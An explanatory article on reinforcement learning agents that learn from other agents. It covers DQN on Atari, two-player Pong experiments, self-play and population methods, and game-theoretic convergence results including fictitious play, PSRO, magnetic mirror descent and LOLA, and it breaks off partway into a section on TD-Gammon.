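# Reinforcement learning agents that learn from other agents and surpass human-designed strategies

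## Learning alone and learning from other agents

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. When the environment contains other agents that are also learning, each agent's improvement changes the problem the others face. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and researchers have since applied this method, called self-play, to Go, chess, poker and video games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-play has produced strategies in these games that surpass human expertise.

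People often support that claim with *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a February 2015 *Nature* paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, but its agent learned alone. The paper is still a good starting point because its method can be applied almost unchanged to two learners, and the differences that appear then come from the second learner.

### Pong as a learning problem

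Pong is the Atari version of table tennis. Each side moves a paddle up and down one edge of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other side's paddle. The first side to reach 21 points wins. For an agent, the *observation* is the picture on the screen. The *actions* are to move up, move down, stand still, or fire, which serves the ball. The *reward* is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most recent systems, the policy comes from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers (its weights) change during training.

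The difficulty is that reward arrives late. A well-angled return earns nothing when the paddle hits the ball, and the point comes a second or two afterwards, if it comes at all. So the agent needs an estimate of what a move is worth in the long run. The usual measure is the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

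Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Mnih and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now. *Value* is the expected discounted return, meaning the average over everything that might happen next. The most useful version is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with accurate action values can simply pick the action with the highest value, without any further planning.

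In the paper's Pong example, all the actions have a value of about 0.7 while the ball is still some way from the agent's paddle, because there is time to correct any of them. A moment later, when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, "up" keeps its high value and "down" falls to about −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point.

### The deep Q-network

Where do these numbers come from? The starting point is an identity, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows:

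$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s, uses the identity to learn the values of actions. The agent takes action $a$, observes the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$, calculates the right-hand side from its current estimates, and moves its estimate for that action slightly towards the result. If there are few enough situations to list in a table, the estimates provably converge to the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. An Atari game has too many possible screens to store in such a table.

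The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. Its input is the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels; a single still picture of Pong would not reveal which way the ball is moving. Its output is one number for each available action. Training reduces the squared gap between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2\right]$$

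The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, and $\theta^-$ for an older copy of them. Researchers already knew that Q-learning with neural networks tended to be unstable, and the older copy is one of two remedies in DQN. Consecutive screens look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one tends to raise it for the next. That raises the target too, so the target moves along with the estimate being trained to match it. DQN therefore computes its targets with a separate *target network*, which it keeps frozen for a fixed number of updates and then refreshes from the main network.

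The other remedy is *experience replay*. DQN stores its most recent million frames and trains on small random samples of them. Successive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order wastes most of them. The agent's current habits also determine what data it collects. If it favours moving left, it sees mostly the left side of the game, and when that habit changes, the data changes abruptly. Random samples from a long memory make these shifts more gradual. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off. An experiment that removes one part of a system to learn what it contributed is called an *ablation*.

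To discover anything, the agent also has to try moves that do not look best. DQN began by acting entirely at random, and over the first million frames the share of random actions fell to one in ten. It trained on about 38 days of play for each game. Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each game but used the same architecture and settings for all of them. They chose the settings through informal trials on five of the games.

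### What DQN beat

The test covered 49 Atari games. DQN did better than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. The forerunner of this system, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), had covered only seven games, with the best results on six. For the comparison with people, Mnih and colleagues used a professional games tester and put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

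$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On 29 games, DQN scored above 75%, the team's threshold for play "comparable" to a human tester's. The tester had practised each game for about two hours and played with the sound off, in episodes of at most five minutes. The tester's scores reasonably represent a competent newcomer, but they are far below the best human play.

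The percentages also need careful interpretation. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN at 1,707% of the human score in Boxing, 1,327% in Breakout and 132% in Pong. When games began from positions that human players had reached, DQN's score dropped to 246% in Boxing and 102% in Pong, but remained high at 1,149% in Breakout. Part of its advantage seems to have depended on familiar starting positions.

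The most famous result also came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores for each brick destroyed. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall first, so that the ball went behind it and destroyed bricks from the back without further hits from the paddle. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which is far-sighted for a system that received only pixels and a score. The paper calls it optimal but does not claim that human players had never thought of it.

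Montezuma's Revenge is at the other end, a game of exploration in which points are rare. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a human reference score of 4,753 and scores of zero for both random play and DQN. An agent that never finds a reward can't learn which actions are better. DeepMind (2020) listed the game among four on which all deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed to score.

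Agent57, a DeepMind system, exceeded the human benchmark on 57 Atari games, according to KDnuggets' *DeepMind Unveils Agent57, the First AI Agents that Outperforms Human Benchmarks* (2020), although the best agent in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still averaged only about 77% of human world records. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) claimed the best results on ten especially hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge, among agents that learn from a single stream of play. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained for one particular game outranked general models that process images and text on 14 of 16 games.

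None of the 2015 results involved a learning opponent. DQN trained on an emulator of the Atari console. In games with an opponent, such as Pong and Boxing, the opponent is part of the game's code and follows the same rules throughout training. DQN learned to beat these programs, but designers wrote them for ordinary players to beat, and the human reference player in the *Dueling Network Architectures* table also beats the Pong program comfortably.

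The DQN paper was important because of its comparisons with earlier learning methods and with a human tester. One of the earlier methods combined screen features that researchers had designed by hand, while DQN learned its own features from pixels. This showed that agents could be trained with less human input, but the experiments didn't test what agents can learn from one another.

### Two learners in one game

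Two years later, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) ran a small-scale experiment with two learning agents in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. They used the published DQN code to train a separate DQN for each paddle in Pong. Neither network received any information about the other except what appeared on the screen.

The change looks minor, but it removes an assumption on which Q-learning rests. Suppose that agent 1 takes action $a_1$ while its opponent follows policy $\pi_2$. The chance that the game moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is then

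$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

When agent 1 plays against Atari's built-in paddle, $\pi_2$ never changes, so $P_1$ never changes either, and agent 1 faces a fixed problem, though it may be a hard one. When the opponent learns, $\pi_2$ changes over time and $P_1$ changes with it, although the rules of Pong stay the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. A shot that used to win points may now lose them, and the replay memory fills up with rallies against an opponent that no longer plays that way. *How friendly is your AI?*, a Robohub article by the same team, notes that it is then unclear whether a "best" strategy exists. Game theory studies whether two such learners settle on stable strategies or keep cycling through them.

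The experimenters varied the reward $\rho$ for scoring from +1 to −1, while the player who let the ball past always received −1. With $\rho = 1$ the game is ordinary Pong, which is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. With $\rho = -1$ both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their interests coincide. Each pair trained for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps. After each round the two networks played ten test games, in which the team recorded how many times the paddles hit the ball per point, how many times the ball bounced off the top and bottom walls between hits, and how long the players took to serve.

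Under the competitive rewards, both agents progressed from missing every ball to playing long, fast exchanges. They served quickly and kept hitting the ball at an angle, which makes it harder to reach. The ball bounced off a wall about once for every paddle hit.

Under the cooperative rewards, wall bounces almost disappeared. In some rallies both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, so accidents do less harm. Nobody had told the agents to form this arrangement or to stop serving, but they learned to do both. With no positive reward available, the surest way to avoid losing the ball is never to put it into play. Rallies began only because the training procedure forces an occasional random action.

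At the intermediate settings, the agents' behaviours did not all change together. The agents avoided serving at every $\rho$ of zero or below. Angled shots stayed common while $\rho$ was positive and became rarer as it fell towards −1. Rally length jumped only near $\rho = -0.75$, where some games reached the cooperative pattern and others did not. The Robohub article describes the transition as smooth, which fits the serving times better than the rallies. A plausible explanation for the jump is that the ideal at any negative $\rho$ is to keep the ball in play for ever, but an agent not skilful enough to do so is better off competing for the smaller penalty.

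In the ordinary competitive game, Tampuu and colleagues compared a DQN trained against another DQN with one trained against Atari's built-in paddle, as in the 2015 paper. The agent with the learning opponent started more slowly because neither side could play at first, whereas the built-in program could. After equal training, it beat the agent trained against the built-in paddle by an average of 21 points to 2.

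Both agents then played four versions of a hand-written program that neither had seen before. The program tries to keep its paddle level with the ball, and the versions differed in how often they could choose a new move, from every frame to every fourth frame. The agent trained in single-player mode lost to all four on average. The agent trained in two-player mode beat the two slowest versions 21–2, beat the next by about 4 points, and lost to the fastest by 1.3 points. The match against the slowest version is the fairest, because DQN also chooses a move every fourth frame.

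Although both agents used the same algorithm, the single-player agent had found an apparent weakness in the built-in program and specialised in exploiting it. This strategy was useless against any other opponent. A learning opponent soon corrects such a weakness, and as it learns it produces a wider range of shots and positions to practise on. The comparison is good evidence because the two agents differed mainly in their training opponent. However, it covers only one simple game, with ten matches for each pairing, and a human programmer could write a better program than one that follows the ball.

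### Self-play, populations and the word "human-designed"

In *self-play*, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. In *population training*, several different agents learn by playing one another. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Tampuu and colleagues call the Pong experiment self-play, although it is strictly population training because its two networks had separate weights.

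Zhang and colleagues describe both with a single scheme. The system keeps a collection of policies. In each round, it sets up a new policy, trains it against opponents drawn from the collection, and adds it to the collection. It then measures how the policies perform and revises the rule for drawing opponents. Methods differ mainly in this rule, which gives the probability that policy $i$ trains against policy $j$. The rule might always select the newest policy or spread training over many older ones. In either case, the opponents are learned rather than written by hand.

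It is harder to define what such agents are supposed to surpass, because "human-designed" has several meanings. It can refer to a hand-written program, such as Pong's built-in paddle or the ball-follower. It can also refer to the way skilled people play, which nobody engineered but which players have developed through practice and teaching. The professional tester in the 2015 study is a rather weak example of skilled play, and a world champion would be a much better one. Hand-written programs and skilled human play are both strategies, and a match can show whether an agent beats them.

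Human input to training means what people add to the learning process beyond the rules of the game: example games to imitate, hand-designed features, or extra rewards for intermediate steps (*reward shaping*). Learning without this input is a separate achievement from beating a human strategy. An agent might study thousands of expert games and then defeat the experts, or learn only from the rules and lose to a simple script, so a match against a champion can't show how much the agent owed to people. To find that out, researchers have to train it again without the human input.

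Even when agents learn without human examples, some human choices remain. The two Pong agents had no example games or hand-made features, but people chose the value of $\rho$, which determined whether the agents tried to beat each other or to keep the ball in play.

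## What theory predicts when every agent is learning

In two-player Pong, each agent's task changed whenever the other agent learned. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) points out that learning against any fixed set of opponents is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which has a best policy. In self-play, the pool of earlier versions keeps growing and the mix of opponents changes with it, so the set is not fixed.

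This makes it hard to say what the learner should aim for. A policy's reward depends on its opponent, and in most games nobody can average over every possible opponent. Game theorists instead look for strategies that do reasonably well against any opponent. Whether learning agents find such strategies is a mathematical question, and for two-player zero-sum games mathematicians have answered much of it.

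### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of all the other players, and $u_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. The *best response* to $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy that earns the most against it:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

When the other players stay fixed, reinforcement learning searches for a best response to them. The DQN that trained against Atari's built-in paddle was learning a best response to that program, and it then lost to other opponents.

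A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Zhang and colleagues write the condition, which must hold for every player $i$, as

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for all } \pi_i$$

so no player gains by changing policy alone. In chess or Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns, a player can follow an equilibrium without ever randomising. Games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves have *imperfect information*, and there an equilibrium often requires players to choose at random, with particular probabilities.

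*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is player 1's expected return and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. The first term is the most that anyone could win in the first seat against $\pi_2$. The second is the lowest return to which anyone in the second seat could hold $\pi_1$. Subtracting one from the other cancels any advantage that the rules give to one seat. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces, the first player wins every game with correct play. Both terms then equal 1 at equilibrium, and exploitability is 0.

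A player with an exploitability of zero who alternates between the two seats will at least break even on average against any opponent, but may not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks each move at random a third of the time only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with shares $r$, $p$ and $s$, then rock scores $s - p$ on average, paper scores $r - s$, and scissors scores $p - r$. The largest of these is the opponent's exploitability, which is 0 only when all three shares are equal.

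Suppose training starts with an agent that always plays rock, and each new agent learns a best response to the latest one. The second agent plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The sequence repeats forever, and every agent has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value. A graph of each agent's results against its predecessor would still look like steady progress, because the newer agent wins every game.

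Zhang and colleagues call a game *non-transitive* if it contains loops in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Some learning algorithms can't escape the loop however long they train. Rudolph and colleagues note that certain value-based methods can express only deterministic policies, and in rock-paper-scissors any predictable move has a counter that always wins. DQN's policy, for example, is deterministic apart from its random exploration.

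In *fictitious play*, which dates from a 1951 paper by George Brown, the agent responds to its whole history instead. At each step it looks at how often it has played each move so far and plays the best response to that mixture. If two moves tie, it picks the one it did not play last time.

| Moves so far | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
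| R1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Paper |
| R1 P1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Paper |
| R1 P2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| R1 P2 S1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Scissors |
| R1 P2 S2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Scissors |
| R1 P2 S3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Rock |

The agent still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but each cycle brings the mixture closer to one third of each. Under this tie rule, exploitability after $n$ moves is exactly $1/n$. It can fall more slowly under other tie rules. For example, if the agent had stayed with paper at the first tie, its counts after four moves would have been one rock and three papers, and scissors would have earned 1/2 against them instead of 1/4.

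Only the mixture of past policies improves, while the latest move on its own is always predictable and has an exploitability of 1. To use the mixture, a player has to draw one of the past policies at random before each game and follow it to the end. This is easy when the policies are three moves, but when each one is a large neural network, it requires storing them all or training another network to imitate their average.

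### What mathematicians have proved

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the mixture in fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever the starting move. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adds that it also converges in a class of games that includes fully cooperative ones, where all players receive the same payoff.

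Outside these classes, it can fail. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in which two players each choose from three moves arranged in a cycle. One player scores when the moves match, the other scores when its own move is one step further round the cycle, and otherwise neither scores. The game resembles rock-paper-scissors, but the payoffs don't sum to zero. The players can repeat each move for longer and longer runs, which grow so quickly that each run outweighs the history before it, and the mixture of moves never settles.

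Fictitious play requires an exact best response at every step. Most learning agents instead change their policies a little at a time, but this doesn't remove the cycles. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that under a broad family of gradual learning rules in zero-sum games, almost every path the players can take returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds even when the players use different rules within this family.

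With steps of a fixed size, the players may even move away from equilibrium. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note that when both players simply follow the gradient of their own payoff, they cycle or diverge at any step size. Hernandez and colleagues also saw policies cycle when they trained agents with a common deep learning algorithm under several versions of self-play in a simple environment.

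These theorems explain why plain self-play might fail in a game like poker. They don't prove that it must fail in any particular system, because practical algorithms contain terms that the theorems leave out.

### Growing a population of best responses

The *double oracle* algorithm keeps a list of policies for each player and treats the choice among them as a smaller game, the *meta-game*. In each round, it computes an equilibrium of the meta-game, finds each player's best response to it among all possible policies, and adds those responses to the lists. When no player can gain by switching to a policy outside the lists, the meta-game equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

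In rock-paper-scissors, an algorithm that starts with only rock adds paper in the first round. If rock and paper are the only options, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the second round adds scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. Exploitability stays at 1 until scissors is added and then drops to 0, while fictitious play would approach 0 without ever reaching it.

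The example also shows double oracle's weakness, because it had to collect every move in the game before it could stop. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this is the worst case, and that many games have equilibria that use only a small part of the available strategies. In those games the list can stay short.

For games with too many policies to search exactly, Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact best response with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO, works as follows:

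1. Start each player with one policy that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of existing policies many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a *meta-strategy*, which gives the probability of drawing each policy.
4. For each player, train a new network against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy, which stays fixed during that training.
5. Add the new networks to the lists and return to step 2.

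The choice in step 3 determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest policy leads to the endless cycle. Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, and weighting policies by the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred a compromise that keeps some probability on every policy, because a network trained only against equilibrium opponents may not have learned how to play in positions those opponents never reach.

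Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO, and a parallel version of it, with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. Neural fictitious self-play is a deep learning version of fictitious play. The PSRO methods reduced exploitability faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. However, the PSRO methods won more against fixed opponents, such as a random player. They suggest that the PSRO networks had learned to recognise and exploit weak play, while neural fictitious self-play was computing a safe equilibrium.

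The main drawback of these methods is the amount of computation they need. Every round requires a complete reinforcement learning run, and the payoff table grows quickly, reaching $K^n$ entries when each of $n$ players has $K$ policies.

### Regularised updates

A second approach changes the learning step so that a single policy settles down, with no list of past policies to keep. *Magnetic mirror descent*, the algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced, is a clear example. Both players repeatedly apply the update

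$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\left[q_t(A)\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here $q_t(A)$ is the current value of action $A$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term favours actions with higher values. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, with strength $\alpha$. A common magnet is the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, with step size $\eta$.

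For a game with a finite set of actions, the update has an explicit solution, which is easiest to read in logarithms:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\log \pi_t(a) + \eta\, q_t(a) + \alpha\eta \log \rho(a)}{1+\alpha\eta} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every action $a$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One update step in rock-paper-scissors shows what the magnet does. Suppose both players choose rock with probability 0.6 and the other two moves with probability 0.2 each. Rock then earns 0, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4, so exploitability is 0.4. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no magnet ($\alpha = 0$), the new probabilities are about 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The players have moved towards paper, as they should, but they also play scissors less, and exploitability rises to 0.43. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 0.5$, the new probabilities are about 0.54, 0.26 and 0.19, and exploitability falls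 to 0.35. Both calculations include the last term of the update, which limits the size of the step, so the magnet alone accounts for the difference.

Sokota and colleagues proved that, for a small enough step size, the policies converge exponentially fast to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes play worse ones. This matches the Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, because the uniform magnet is already the Nash equilibrium there, but the two differ in most games. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that when they differ, exploitability stays above zero as long as the magnet is fixed.

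Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to close this gap, weakening the magnet over time and letting it trail behind the current policy. They tested both on four small games, including Leduc poker, and exploitability kept falling. The results matched or beat those of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, the standard method for calculating poker strategies, which tracks how much better each action would have done at each decision and plays the actions that would have done better more often. An improved version of that method, CFR+, still performed best. These results are experimental, and *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with a weakening or switching magnet.

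### Does the specialised machinery help?

Many reinforcement learning systems use *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The best known, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much one update can change the policy and usually includes a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. In the 2022 experiments by Sokota and colleagues, PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with training, but they had tuned their own method and left PPO on its default settings.

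Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the settings were the problem. PPO has three parts that closely resemble the three terms of the magnetic mirror descent update. It optimises for reward, its entropy bonus acts much like a uniform magnet, and it limits the size of each step. They hypothesised that well-tuned policy-gradient methods would do at least as well as methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation.

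To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games: a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations for a player to face, far more than the small poker games in earlier studies. They ran seven algorithms on each game with 50 settings, repeating each setting three times. They then took the best five settings for each algorithm and game and ran each one ten more times from fresh random starts. This made 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

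PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy-gradient method performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms did better. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD, an earlier regularised method, came close in some games. PSRO did poorly in most games, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. The algorithms ranked similarly when their trained policies played each other.

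Rudolph and colleagues say that their study, though large and unusually careful about measurement, does not establish their hypothesis. Four of the five games are alike. The team tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary runs also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The team tuned the rival methods itself while expecting them to lose, so it published its settings and results in full for others to check.

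The result also doesn't contradict the theorems about cycling. The successful settings used more entropy regularisation than is usual for agents that learn alone, so these agents were not following the plain gradient of their payoff. The study does call into question the need for a large pool of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides a later example in a much larger game. Earlier systems for strategy games had relied on elaborate pools, such as the league of past players and specialised exploiters used to train DeepMind's AlphaStar. Straka and colleagues trained their agent only against its current policy, using PPO with an entropy bonus, and it took first place on the game's public ranking. Strong play in this game therefore didn't require a pool, but the agent may still be exploitable, since the other ranked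 players are not best responses to it.

### Shaping what the opponent learns

In every method so far, an agent responds to other agents' current or past policies without accounting for how its own behaviour affects what they learn next. In a zero-sum game this may only slow learning, but when both players could gain by cooperating, it can lead to a result that is bad for both.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. In a single round, defecting is the best response to either choice. When the game repeats forever, it has many equilibria. In one, both players always defect and average −2 per round. In another, both play *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then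 copies the other player's last move, and they average −1. Knowing that both are equilibria is not enough to predict which of them a pair of learners will reach.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learning rule for this problem, known as LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the players' expected returns. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, as though $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

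$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

which is its return after the opponent has taken one naive learning step of size $\eta$. Because $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, the agent can influence that step. With $\delta$ as the agent's own step size, its update becomes

$$\delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

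The first term is naive learning. In the second, the mixed derivative of $V^2$ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's learning, and the factor before it describes whether that effect on agent 2 would benefit agent 1. A policy of answering defection with defection means agent 2 gets more reward by learning to cooperate, so the second term pushes agent 1 toward that policy.

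Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of one round and trained pairs of identical learners 50 times. Naive pairs learned to defect and averaged −1.98 per round. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for naive pairs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) cites this as evidence that self-interested agents can reach a socially optimal outcome with a suitable learning rule.

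The rule also helped in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is to play heads and tails equally often. LOLA agents reached this equilibrium in 99% of cases and naive learners in none. In the Coin Game, two agents with neural networks collect coins on a grid, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners collected coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That figure fell to around 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

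That access to parameters is a strong assumption, and so is assuming that the opponent learns naively. When two LOLA agents meet, each predicts a naive learning step that the other will not take. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. As a result, LOLA can push agents away from stable points where they ought to stay. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this failure to the same expectation. Its corrected rule keeps a term that Foerster and colleagues dropped from their calculation, and scales down the shaping term by a factor that adapts during training.

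Opponent shaping can also benefit one agent at the other's expense. A LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent gained nothing by anticipating LOLA's learning step. They left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

### Where the guarantees stop

Low exploitability is a property of two-player zero-sum games and does not carry over to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, a player can use an equilibrium strategy from one training run against an equilibrium opponent from another without losing anything. But suppose two cooperating drivers earn a point each if they keep to the same side of the road. Keeping left together and keeping right together are both equilibria, so two training runs can each produce a perfect pair, yet a driver from one run may collide every time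 with a driver from the other.

Lanctot and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in laser tag, a grid game in which agents score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained several pairs of agents in identical conditions, changing only the random seed, and then swapped members between pairs. On the smallest map, the new pairs' combined score was 34% lower than that of the original pairs. On the largest, where agents could see less of the game, it was 72% lower. The parallel version of PSRO, which trains agents against a varied population, reduced these losses to about 6% and 15%. There was almost no loss in two other games, where the agents did not need to adapt to each other. An agent's results with its training partner can therefore greatly overstate how well it plays with others.

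The other gap is between the algorithms in the proofs and the networks that people train. Robinson's theorem and the guarantee for double oracle both assume exact best responses. PSRO replaces them with whatever a network has learned when training stops. The proof for magnetic mirror descent covers policies in a particular mathematical form, with exact action values. Sokota and colleagues also tested a version that updates each decision separately, which resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. They observed convergence but had no guarantee of it.

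Exploitability also becomes harder to measure as games grow. When it can't be calculated exactly, researchers train an opponent to attack the policy and record how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more. Stratego, a board game with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, is far too large for exact calculation. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program designed around the theory. It matches the size of its updates to the strength of regularisation to damp the cycles, but the researchers judged its strength by playing it against people.

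## Matches against hand-written programs and human champions

When researchers cannot calculate exploitability, they use matches instead. A match measures only how one policy did against one opponent under one set of conditions, and luck can decide a short one. In 1979, BKG, a hand-written backgammon program by Hans Berliner, won a short match against the reigning world champion. But Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against players of that class. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports both the match and the estimate, and the estimate is probably the better guide to BKG's strength.

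### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. An ordinary win scores one point. A gammon, which is a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board, scores two. A doubling cube lets either player offer to double the stakes.

Backgammon has 21 possible dice combinations and about 20 legal moves for each, which made deep search impractical in the 1990s. Programs had to evaluate positions accurately instead, and programmers usually spent years working with experts to write a formula for this. TD-Gammon, which Tesauro built at IBM, learned its own formula. Its neural network estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon from a given position. The program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move with the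 best score. During training, the same network chose the moves for both sides.

The learning rule, TD(λ), takes its name from temporal differences, the gaps between successive predictions:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

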